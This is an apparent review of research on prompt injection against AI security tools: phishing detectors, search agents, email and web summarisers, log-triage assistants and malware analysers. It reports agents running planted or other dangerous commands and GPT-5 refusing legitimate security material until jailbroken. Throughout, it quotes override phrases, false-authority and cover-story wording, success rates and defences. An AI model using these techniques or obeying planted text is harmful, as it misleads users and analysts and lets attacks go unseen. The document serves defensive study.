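An attacker can place a message even in the web address. When the researchers left the page unchanged and added phrases such as "security education" to the address, the attack succeeded in 20% of cases with GPT-5 and 33.5% with Grok 4 Fast. The detailed prompt cut these rates to 1% and 2%.

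On 250 legitimate but little-known websites, the InjectDefuser defence raised the false-positive rate of Gemma 3, a weaker model, from 6.5% to 25.2%. GPT-5's rate was 1.2% with InjectDefuser and 1.6% with the simple prompt. A vendor that chooses a small model to save money may therefore have to accept either more successful attacks or many more false alarms.

### Hidden text compared with visible lies

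Attackers do not always need to hide anything. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden text with openly visible false claims in attacks on search agents, which look up a question on the web and write an answer from the results. For 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, the researchers replaced some search results with fabricated ones. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the attacker's product or service.

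Each of the 13 models was tested on 308 cases, with every question run once under each of six kinds of attack and once without an attack. Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable overall.

| What the attacker planted | Search results replaced | Average success over 13 models | Success against Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
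| False claim only in the short excerpt shown by the search engine | 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Visible page that imitates an authority | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three visible sources that agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three visible sources linked by citations | 3 | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The first two attacks used the same visible page and hiding places, and differed only in the wording of the hidden text. One gave the model instructions, and the other stated false facts. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the false facts worked about eight times as often as the instructions. The model seems to have recognised most of the instructions as text to ignore, but was less likely to reject statements that looked like evidence.

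The attacks with three sources had an advantage because they replaced three results instead of one. In a further test with Gemini 3 Flash, the false-agreement attack succeeded 39% of the time with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Even one visible source did better than hidden facts. Repeating an identical source made almost no difference, so the agent was responding to apparent agreement between different sources.

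Success rates varied widely by model. The attacks never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and succeeded in 0.8% of cases against GPT-5.4-mini. But GPT-5.4-mini's low rate did not hold for software installation. When Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for an AI agent and planted three sources praising an invented one, GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten cases and supplied the installation command. Claude rejected it in all ten, but without an attack it also wrongly rejected the genuine software in eight of ten cases.

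The 0.3% success rate for hidden instructions is much lower than the rates against phishing detectors, but the tasks differ. A phisher controls everything on the page, whereas the search agents had up to nine other results to compare with the planted one. Koide and colleagues also used older models, counted refusals as successes and included false explanations among their messages. In both studies, plausible false information worked better than instructions.

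Chen and colleagues guaranteed that the fabricated pages would appear in the search results, whereas a real attacker would have to get them ranked. They also used GPT-5.4-mini to judge the answers, including its own, though a limited check with another company's model agreed with its judgments. The assistants were asked to recommend something, so the percentages don't measure how often they would miss a phishing page. Still, an assistant that searches the web to check an unfamiliar supplier could find fabricated pages that support each other in the same way. Email agents have a similar problem. The attacks in *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) used only visible persuasion, with no fake system commands, and four of the nine agents tested detected fewer than 10% of them.

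### Summaries that contain the attacker's warning

In most of these attacks, the hidden text tries to make the assistant overlook a threat, but it can also make the assistant produce one. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw in the Gmail button that summarises an email with Google's Gemini. A researcher reported it to 0din, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding such flaws.

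The attacker puts an instruction in an email and hides it with white or zero-sized letters. The recipient sees an ordinary message and asks Gemini for a summary. Gemini reads the email's code, including the instruction, and ends its summary by warning that the recipient's Gmail password has been stolen and giving the attacker's phone number to call. Since the email contains no link or attachment, a filter that checks only those won't flag it.

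Similar attacks were first reported in 2024, and Google had already published defences against them, but Figueroa says this one still worked. According to TechBriefly (2025), Google replied that it was strengthening its protections and had seen no evidence of criminals using the method.

In May 2026 the security vendor Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, which describes a similar attack through web pages. In one test, a user opened the introduction page of a software project in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. Permiso had added an instruction to the page. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then added a notice that someone had connected a new device to the user's account, with a link. The attack also worked on an ordinary web page that Permiso had built.

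Permiso doesn't mention making the instruction on the project's page invisible. That may not have been necessary, because people often ask for a summary to avoid reading to the end.

The way ChatGPT displayed answers made the attack more convincing. Language models usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images. The ChatGPT website made the Markdown link clickable without showing that it came from the summarised page. It also loaded images automatically, so Permiso could place a QR code in the answer for the user to scan with a phone. Loading an image revealed the user's IP address to whoever hosted it.

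These attacks remove the evidence a careful person would use to decide whether to trust a message or page. An email has a sender and a web page has an address, but in an assistant's summary, the attacker's words appear as part of the answer. A help-desk worker who asks for a summary of a suspicious email could receive a version of the scam that is more convincing than the original.

Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April 2026. OpenAI first said it could not reproduce the attack. After a revised report on 1 May, OpenAI classified the problem as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso doesn't say how many attempts it made or whether OpenAI has since fixed the display. According to The Hacker News (2026), Permiso had shown in March that instructions in an email could also influence Microsoft Copilot's summaries.

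Figueroa recommends removing invisible text before the model receives the email, and checking the summary for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security warnings. Checking the summary would catch both of these attacks, but it would also flag an accurate summary of a genuine message from a bank. He also suggests telling the model to ignore text hidden by styling, which can help only if the model still receives the styling.

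### Hidden text in real attacks

The Gmail and ChatGPT cases were demonstrations. Criminals mostly hide text in their emails for a different purpose, to get the message past an automated scanner.

An early example is a phishing email from 20 August 2025 that warned of an expiring Gmail password. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* reports that it contained hidden prompts intended to confuse automated analysis. According to Red Hot Cyber, the prompts were in one of the email's MIME sections and included a request for ten different perspectives. Processing such a request might keep a model from detecting the phishing.

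A fake Booking.com invoice emailed on 6 September 2025 contained hidden text instructing a language model to classify the email as benign. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reported the attack, citing an analysis by the vendor StrongestLayer. The hidden text also included irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that first identify a message's language.

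Some criminals hide text that contains no instructions. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes a fake health-insurance email that hid part of a story from a fiction website. Sublime Security, the email security vendor that found the email, thought the senders wanted a filter to mistake it for a creative newsletter.

Scholten and Filar (June 2026), who work at Sublime, wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection attacks they were seeing were attempts to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools. Sublime sells protection against emails containing such attacks, and its observations provide little evidence about injection on websites. Hidden text is also evidence only of what the sender wanted, since a scanner may have ignored it.

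Hidden instructions on websites usually have other aims. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The websites' own operators had written 81% of them. In a larger collection that included two other sources, the most common instruction was to return random numbers, and many others were meant to protect content from AI systems or expose automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. Roughly 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers never display.

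Koide and colleagues looked for prompt injection on real phishing sites and found no clear examples. Their search relied on 3,963 known phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". It would have missed a sentence that merely describes a false login page as a training exercise, the type of injection that worked best against phishing detectors. Criminals may not have adopted the method on phishing sites, or they may be using wording that is harder to search for.

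A security tool can treat instructions addressed to an AI as a warning sign in themselves, because there is little reason for a genuine sign-in page to include text telling a language model how to classify it. But many ordinary site owners also write instructions for AI, so blocking every page that contains them would cause false alarms.

### Finding stored text that people cannot see

PhantomLint, the tool that Murray developed, looks for instructions that are both suspicious and invisible. A search for suspicious wording alone would flag every article about prompt injection, because such articles quote the instructions openly. PhantomLint therefore checks each suspicious passage in four steps:

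1. It divides a PDF file or web page into small blocks of text and compares each block with ten suspicious phrases. A language model measures similarity in meaning, so the wording need not match exactly.
2. For each suspicious block, it finds the part of the page where the text should appear and makes a picture of that area.
3. It uses OCR to read the picture and lists any stored words that are missing from it.
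4. It raises an alarm if the missing words overlap with the suspicious ones.

PhantomLint reports words such as "ignore all previous instructions" only if OCR can't find them on the displayed page, for example because they are white on white. The test doesn't depend on how the author hid the text, so it also works for hiding methods that nobody has listed. OCR can sometimes read text too faint for people, so PhantomLint first blurs low-contrast areas to reduce this problem.

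Murray made 26 test documents that covered all nine hiding methods, including a font that drew every letter as a blank. PhantomLint found the hidden text in all of them. It also found at least part of the hidden instruction in each of 113 real documents, including 65 CVs and 42 academic papers. It raised no alarm for six documents that displayed their instructions openly. It raised only false alarms, three in total, on 3,257 papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, a rate of about 0.09%.

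The perfect detection rate is partly a result of how Murray found the real documents. He located most of them by searching the web for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's list, so the tool had an easier task than it would with unfamiliar wording. Murray chose the conference papers because the organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

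The tool's ten phrases limit its use in security work. Most concern peer review or job applications, and none mentions phishing or malware. A hidden sentence about a university's security training would probably not resemble any of them closely enough to trigger the picture check. A security team could write its own list, but a broader list would send more harmless text to OCR and probably cause more false alarms. The tool is also slow, averaging 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop.

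PhantomLint examines the text in a web page's document structure, so it appears to miss instructions in comments and in the metadata that describes the page. It cannot find an instruction inside an image, because it starts from stored text. It would probably miss LayerX's page too, because the fan fiction and random characters stored there resemble nothing on the list. It also does not check for visible false claims, which were the most effective attacks on search agents.

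## Attacker-written text in logs, alerts and malware samples

Attackers can get text in front of an assistant more easily through security logs than through a web page or an email, because the systems they attack record some of their words and send them to the SOC. They don't need to make the text invisible either, because few people read raw logs line by line, which is a large part of why security teams give the logs to an assistant.

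### Log fields that an attacker fills in

When a browser requests a page, it sends the page's address and a "user agent", a line of text that names the browser and operating system. The server logs both. It doesn't verify the user agent, so anyone who sends requests with a script can put a sentence there instead. They can do the same with the username in a failed sign-in and the name in a DNS query, which asks for the network address of a website or server. The defender's own system supplies other fields, such as the time and whether the request succeeded, so these are more trustworthy.

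SOCs keep the fields that attackers control because the evidence is often there. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker puts database commands into a web address or form, hoping the server will run them. The log records that address, and a detection rule needs its exact wording. The attacker can also include a sentence in the address telling an AI assistant that the log entry is harmless. The attacker doesn't need an account, and the request doesn't have to succeed, because servers also log failed requests.

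Neaves (2025), in *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, demonstrated prompt injection through three kinds of log. He told language models that they were SOC assistants and asked them to summarise log entries. In a web server's log, he put an instruction in the user agent field to replace the request's source address with a false one and not mention the change, and the summary gave the false address. The same method worked through the username in a failed remote login to a server.

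The third demonstration used a failed Windows sign-in. Windows recorded all 120 characters that Neaves entered as the username, although he had read that the limit was 20, and another 120 in the domain field. His instruction made the summary attribute the sign-in attempt to a computer in the payroll department. An analyst could then investigate the wrong machine while the real attack continued. Microsoft told Neaves that the long fields did not meet its threshold for an immediate fix.

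Neaves shows one successful answer for each instruction, withholds the models' names and doesn't say how many attempts he made. He tested assistants he had built himself rather than a commercial SIEM product, and he reports no criminal use of the method. His employer, LevelBlue, sells managed security services. An analyst could catch the false address by comparing the summary with the log.

### Four messages and three security tasks

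In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such messages work. They assumed a remote attacker who has no credentials and knows that a language model reads the logs, but doesn't know the model's prompt. The model could not run commands or change records, so the attacker could only influence the output the analyst saw.

For each test condition they generated 200 synthetic log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious entries included SQL injection, scanning and attempts to sign in with stolen passwords. The researchers added a message to one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry, and left the harmless ones alone. They used four kinds of message:

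- A direct command told the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry benign.
- A false claim of authority posed as a note from a SOC administrator who had approved the entry.
- An imitation of log structure marked a false end to the log and then stated a benign verdict, as if another system had already reached it.
- A disguised command put a label for encoded data in front of an ordinary command.

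GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, performed three tasks with these entries: classifying them, summarising them and recommending a response. The suppression rate is the share of malicious entries that the model labelled benign in the classification task. The injection success rate extends this measure to the other tasks. A recommendation counted as a success for the attacker if it advised no action or discouraged escalation. A summary counted if it accepted the message's claim, left out the attack or wrongly concluded that the entry was benign.

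The researchers also compared four ways of setting up the model. The simple prompt gave it a role and the log fields in one block of text. The marked-fields prompt put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The keyword filter added a step that replaced suspicious phrases before they reached the model. The restricted-output setup used marked fields without the filter and limited the answer to fixed labels or prewritten sentences.

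| Task | Message | Simple prompt | Marked fields | Keyword filter | Restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification | Imitated log structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
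| Summary | Imitated log structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated log structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct commands never changed a classification, probably because developers train models to resist that familiar wording. A false claim of administrator approval made the model label about 82 of the 120 malicious entries benign. Pandey and Bhujang think the model still recognised the signs of an attack but gave them less weight than the claimed approval.

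The disguised command failed in every test, so the table omits it. But the researchers never encoded the command, so this result is weak evidence about messages that a model would have to decode.

### Why summaries were the weakest task

A model that summarises an entry, rather than only assigning it a label, also has to decide which evidence matters, what to leave out and how much doubt to express. An attacker can benefit from a change in any of these decisions.

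With the simple prompt, attacks that imitated log structure succeeded in 96% of summaries. The model left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. The suppression rate for these summaries was 0% because the model did not give them a benign label. A monitoring program that looked only for benign labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

In the paper's own, less subtle example, the entry contained an obvious SQL injection, and the model described it as routine traffic that "has been classified as benign". A search for the word "benign" would have found that summary, so the suppression rate apparently counts only a formal label.

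Pandey and Bhujang don't report a test without an added message, which would show how often the model misses attacks on its own. The test with the disguised command is a reasonable substitute, because none of its summaries failed. The 96% result therefore seems to come from the imitated structure, not from a general weakness at summarising logs.

Omissions are a concern for products that summarise incidents automatically, such as Security Copilot. An analyst can check a wrong label, but can notice an omission only if they know what the summary should have contained.

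### How much the defences helped

Averaged over all tasks and messages, the attack success rate was 26.6% with the simple prompt, 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the keyword filter and 11.8% with restricted output. These averages make every setup look safer than it was, because a quarter of the tests used the disguised command, which never worked. Without those tests, the average is about 35% with the simple prompt and 16% with restricted output.

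An attacker would also choose the most effective message. Against restricted output, the best message succeeded in 33% of classifications, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations. Against the keyword filter, it succeeded in 22%, 35% and 21%, so by this measure the filter did at least as well, even though attacks succeeded more often against it on average. However, the filter had an advantage because the researchers wrote both the messages and the list of phrases to remove, whereas an attacker could use phrases that aren't on the list.

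Restricting the output made one attack, the false claim of authority, more effective. It succeeded on 18 of the 120 malicious entries (15%) when the researchers only marked the fields, and on 40 (33%) when they also restricted the output. The margin of error with 120 entries is roughly seven to nine percentage points, so this increase is probably real. The smaller rise to 22% with the keyword filter may be due to chance.

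Pandey and Bhujang explain that restricting the model's answers can't prevent the false claim from influencing it, because the restriction applies after the model has read the claim. When the model then has to choose between two answers, its deference to the supposed administrator pushes more decisions towards "benign". Only the limited choice can account for the increase, because the model also read the claim when the fields were marked but its answers weren't restricted. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and elsewhere their paper describes three labels, including "suspicious", instead of two.

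Restricted output still keeps the attacker's words out of the answer, a benefit these rates don't measure. An instruction in a log therefore could not produce a false security warning like those in the Gmail and ChatGPT demonstrations.

The percentages apply to one small, old model and to artificial logs. Real logs contain shortened and reformatted text, which might spoil an attacker's message or make it harder to filter. The researchers also did not let an attacker revise a message after seeing the model's answer. They included harmless entries to expose any defence that labelled everything malicious, but reported no results for them, so each defence's false alarm rate is unknown.

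Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from the results of earlier research. The simulation predicted that direct commands would succeed in 92% of classifications with the simple prompt, but none succeeded against the real model. They conclude that simulations are a poor substitute for testing a model. The mismatch is also a reason not to apply their percentages to models from 2026.

### Newer models that read logs

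Tests on newer models show a similar difference. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found that fixed commands almost never worked against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, while plausible cover stories did.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that diagnose faults in cloud services. Their task differs from alert triage, but they read the same kinds of log and can also run commands. Shah wrote 32 malicious messages and placed them in logs, error reports and similar records. Many were disguised as repair instructions and cited an invented procedure number. Each model received each message five times, and the test system intercepted the models' commands before they could run.

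| Model | Issued the planted command when allowed to make repairs | Issued it when told only to investigate | Noticed the injection when allowed to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 21% |
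| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 72% |

The wording of the message strongly affected the results. In five attempts with each message, GPT-4o never followed an obvious override but always followed a message that cited a standard procedure. Devstral's output justified a planted command on the grounds that the logs documented the solution.

A model could also notice an attack and still do damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a command as suspicious, removed the web address that would have received stolen data, and issued the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19% of the attack trials and in none of the trials with harmless logs. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 16% and 18%, so there is no sign that the attacks made it issue dangerous commands more often. Shah identified dangerous commands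 by matching text patterns and had not checked how accurate this was.

Two filters sold to detect prompt injection missed nearly all of the 32 messages. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one and Google's Model Armor flagged none, although both recognised the same messages outside a log. Amazon's filter did not inspect this kind of input. Shah thinks the surrounding timestamps, service names and error codes make an instruction look like routine operational text. Shah works for Amazon but did the study independently. In response to Shah's report, Google said that bypasses of its AI guardrails are outside the scope of its reward programme.

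Telling the agent not to make repairs was much more effective, except with Llama. Shah recommends going further and giving such agents read-only access, which would prevent harmful changes even if the model obeyed a message. Read-only access would not prevent false summaries, which the model in *Poisoning the Watchtower* produced without any ability to act.

### Malware with text for AI analysers

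Besides code, programs contain text such as error messages, file names and the name of the company that made them. Malware analysts extract this text as evidence, and AI tools receive it along with a list of the system functions that the program calls. A malware author can therefore add a sentence that the program never uses but an AI analyser will read.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the first publicly documented example. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. The program contained a command to ignore all previous instructions, act as a calculator and report that there was no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 did not follow the command in Check Point's tests. Skynet was probably a prototype, because it looked unfinished and some of it only printed the data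 it was supposed to steal.

A malicious software package reported in December 2025 was published on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, under a name that imitated a popular code-checking tool. When a developer installed it, it sent the passwords and access keys stored in their working environment to the attacker. The package also contained a sentence, unused by the program, that told the reader to forget everything and said the code was legitimate. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads since February 2024.

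Koi, the security vendor that found the sentence, says it doesn't know whether the sentence fooled any tool. A simpler explanation for the package's long survival is that researchers flagged an earlier version in February 2024, but vulnerability databases did not extend the warning to later versions and npm never removed the package.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt in Mac malware that steals browser data and stored passwords and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security vendor SentinelOne, attributes the malware with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages reporting problems such as expired access, a full disk or a lack of memory. The messages imitate the markers that an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file's contents.

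These messages seem meant to make an AI agent abandon the analysis, which would help the attacker if the software treated an unfinished analysis as "no threat found". SentinelLABS doesn't report testing whether they work. The antivirus engines on VirusTotal had not detected the file when the report appeared, but the messages probably didn't affect that because they target language models.

SentinelLABS also mentions two cases. Malware called Hades opened with a false header meant to confuse AI analysis, and leaked Shai-Hulud code contained a string intended to stop Claude Code from examining it. Criminals and at least one state-aligned group have put such text into real malware, but none of these reports shows that it changed a verdict in practice.

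### Tests with more convincing messages

Skynet's clumsy command failed, but a better message might work. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) used an automated search to generate text that misled an AI agent about what a program did. The agent was reverse engineering the program by reading code that other software had reconstructed from it.

In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) then tried to detect such text before the agent read it. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that they found all 20 attacks in a plain list of the programs' text, but only 15 of 24 altered functions in the reconstructed code. Attacks adapted to avoid their classifier succeeded in 13 of 20 cases.

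In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added unused text to real malware. The text falsely described the malware as part of a security product instead of giving a command. Security products have legitimate reasons to monitor the keyboard, the screen and other programs, so the description gave an innocent explanation for the malware's suspicious functions without hiding them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the original files as malicious. With the false description, it classified 30 of them as benign, whereas direct commands changed none of its verdicts to benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never classified any of the 35 files as benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 71% of them as less than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 43% that way. Some of those lower ratings may not be due to the attack, because the researchers used Gemini's original verdicts as the baseline for all three models.

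Gemini accepted the story less often when it didn't fit the malware. The researchers applied a similar description to Linux malware, much of which was designed to infect internet-connected devices and did not resemble a security product, and Gemini accepted it for 16 of 40 files. They used their own analysis tool throughout, so the results don't show how any commercial product would perform.

Choi and colleagues also tested a prompt warning the model that an attacker could have written any text or product information in the file. The warning cut the number of files that Gemini wrongly called benign from 29 to 15 of 35. They recommend that ordinary software first check the claims in the file, for example by testing whether it has a valid digital signature from the company named in it. The model would then receive the result separately from the claims.

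### Controls outside the model

Santos-Grueiro tested a way to limit the damage when an attacker's text misleads a model. He built 20 small programs containing planted text and had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 analyse them. The models proposed the attacker's unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, and never with clean versions of the programs. Presenting the text explicitly as data reduced this to 15 cases. A separate program then compared each proposed action with what the analyst had authorised. It blocked all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed the same action in all 40 cases where the analyst had requested it.

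The planted text did not always influence the models. When Santos-Grueiro used 16 other programs and real analysis tools, neither model proposed the unsafe action in any of 32 sessions, so the separate check had nothing to block.

Santos-Grueiro applied the same approach to evidence. Three analysis tools may each report the same sentence from a malicious file, which makes one claim by the attacker look like three findings that agree. A rule that counted each report separately accepted a false claim in all 32 test cases. When the software traced the reports back to their common source and counted them once, it accepted none of the false claims and kept all 32 true ones. The model's free-text answer still repeated the false claim every time, so he had to generate the final report from the approved claims alone to keep it out.

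These controls need a reliable record of where each piece of text came from. Santos-Grueiro had one because he made the programs himself and recorded how each tool obtained its output. A SIEM already has part of this record because it stores user agents, usernames and source addresses in separate fields. Joining the fields into one block of text for the model, as the simple prompt in *Poisoning the Watchtower* did, removes that separation.

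Pandey and Bhujang propose a similar rule for triage, though they did not test it. The model would have to cite the specific fields that support a benign judgement, and it could recommend taking no action only if software could verify that evidence. A matching entry in the organisation's own record of approved security tests would count, but a note in the request's user agent field claiming an administrator's approval would not, because whoever sent the request wrote it.

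## How often AI triage closes real attacks

An AI assistant can close an alert about a real attack even when nobody has planted text for it to read. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving a model alerts whose causes they already know and counting the attacks whose alerts it closes. The share of attacks missed ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the alerts and the evidence the model was given.

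### Fewer false alarms, but fewer attacks too

Canale simulated a company with 200 employees, 35 log sources and about 415,000 logged events a day, based on what Google has published about its own systems. The simulation included 26 types of attack, as well as harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an incident.

Ordinary detection software combined weak signals about the same person or device into alerts. A language model received each alert with up to 25 of the underlying events and some details about the people and devices involved. If the model labeled an alert "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it.

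The main test covered 73 attacks over a day and a half. The detection software raised alerts for only 39 of them, so recall was 53% before the model processed any data.

| Setup | False alarms per day | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attacks left with no alert | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software only | 32.7 | – | – | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 30% |
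| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a stricter rule for closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 | 38% |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 37% |
| Gemini 4 with tools to search for more evidence | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 | 41% |

One attack can set off several alerts, so an attack counts as lost in the table only if the model closed every alert about it. With only 39 detected attacks, the difference between the two Gemini models may be due to chance.

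Flash-Lite removed 17 attacks from the queue. It would still look like a great success to an analyst, because the queue shrank from 76 alerts a day to 22 and the share of alerts that were real rose from 57% to 88%.

None of the model's answers cited an event that was missing from its input. All 169 verdicts stayed the same in a repeat run, so rerunning the model would not have exposed the errors. When Canale withheld the records that link people to their devices and accounts, Flash-Lite's recall fell from 30% to 21%, with no reduction in false alarms. A sign-in from an unfamiliar laptop, for example, is hard to judge without knowing who owns the laptop.

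The simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would. In a real SOC, the closed alerts would contain fewer attacks, so each one would be harder to find. The simulation was also easier than real work in some ways, because it logged every system completely.

### Cover stories

Canale then used another language model as an attacker. This model wrote text for the fields that a real attacker can fill in, such as a program's file path or the stated reason for using an emergency privilege. It received only the verdict, and could revise its text and try again.

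Flash-Lite closed 19 of the 46 attacks in this test without a cover story. Cover stories made it close 22% of the remaining 27 on the attacker's first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 attacks without a cover story. With cover stories, it closed 17% of the remaining 24 on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that share.

One successful text was a claim that the site reliability team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Others made a command look like a routine health check or included a ticket number. Like the false explanations in logs and malware, these texts contained no instructions, so a filter for instructions would have nothing to remove.

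### Why another test reached 98%

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The researchers gave four models 135 alerts from network monitoring tools and asked whether each was a real attack or a false alarm. The alerts came from two public collections of recorded traffic.

| Model | First set: attacks recognised | First set: false alarms recognised | First set: accuracy | Second set: attacks recognised | Second set: false alarms recognised | Second set: accuracy |
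|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 98% | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 96% | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 89% | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 75% | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 | 51.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from the second half of 2025, and GPT-4o mini from 2024.

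The second set provides very little evidence about missed attacks because it included only five attacks. Every model caught four of them, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 38% to 96%. A program that closed all 35 alerts without reading them would have been 85.7% accurate, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner. The first set is more informative because half of its alerts were attacks.

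The models also had an easier task than in Canale's simulation. Each alert came with a recording of about 10,000 packets of network traffic, so the models didn't have to search for the evidence. Many of the attacks were port scans, password guessing or attempts to overwhelm a server, which tend to leave obvious patterns in traffic. Canale's attacks could leave traces in several systems, and some of the harmless activity was included to be mistaken for an attack.

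Jajodia and colleagues found a similar drop when they gave the models harder work. In 25 investigations with several questions each, GPT-5 answered an average of 81% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only five investigations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in eight. GPT-5 also refused some of the material as a policy violation, so the researchers got it to finish by using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions.

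### When a search finds nothing

An analyst usually starts with an alert and has to decide what else to look up. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called ALERT-BENCH that works this way. The test replays four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and gives the model one alert at a time. The model can search the SIEM before it closes the alert or sends it to an analyst.

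Tsegai and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. They compared five common ways of organising an investigation. The simplest allowed up to three searches followed by a verdict, and it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The others used more searches, a majority vote among three investigations, or a review of the model's own answer. They missed more, up to 70.2%.

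Many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned no records. In the method where each search guided the next, GPT-4.1 closed 98.6% of attack alerts when every search came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result can mean nothing happened, but it can also mean the model searched the wrong hour or name.

Closing an alert after an empty search looks reasonable only because most alerts are harmless. Across all five methods, GPT-4.1 closed 1,148 alerts without having found any records. Of these, 937 were harmless and 211, or 18%, were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole test, so an empty search was practically no evidence that an alert was safe to close.

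Asking the model to check its own work didn't solve this. One review step corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. Another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, reducing the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. Most of the evidence was available, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by at least one of the five methods.

### Stricter rules for closing an alert

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a procedure called AIDA, which divides the investigation among four components. Three are separate calls to a language model, and the fourth, the Executor, is ordinary software that runs the searches.

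1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests evidence, with up to five searches in a round. The Executor runs each search and adds the result to a permanent record, marking whether it found something, found nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the entries that support it. If it has used all its searches, it has to decide from the evidence it has.
3. The Adversary receives the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for missing information that could change it.
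4. The Judge compares the two. It can send the alert to an analyst only if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can close the alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation, or if the search was complete enough to justify closing it. Otherwise it names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a maximum of three.

In one example, the Strategist proposed that seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes were an attack. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins and that all seven came from the same internal address, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

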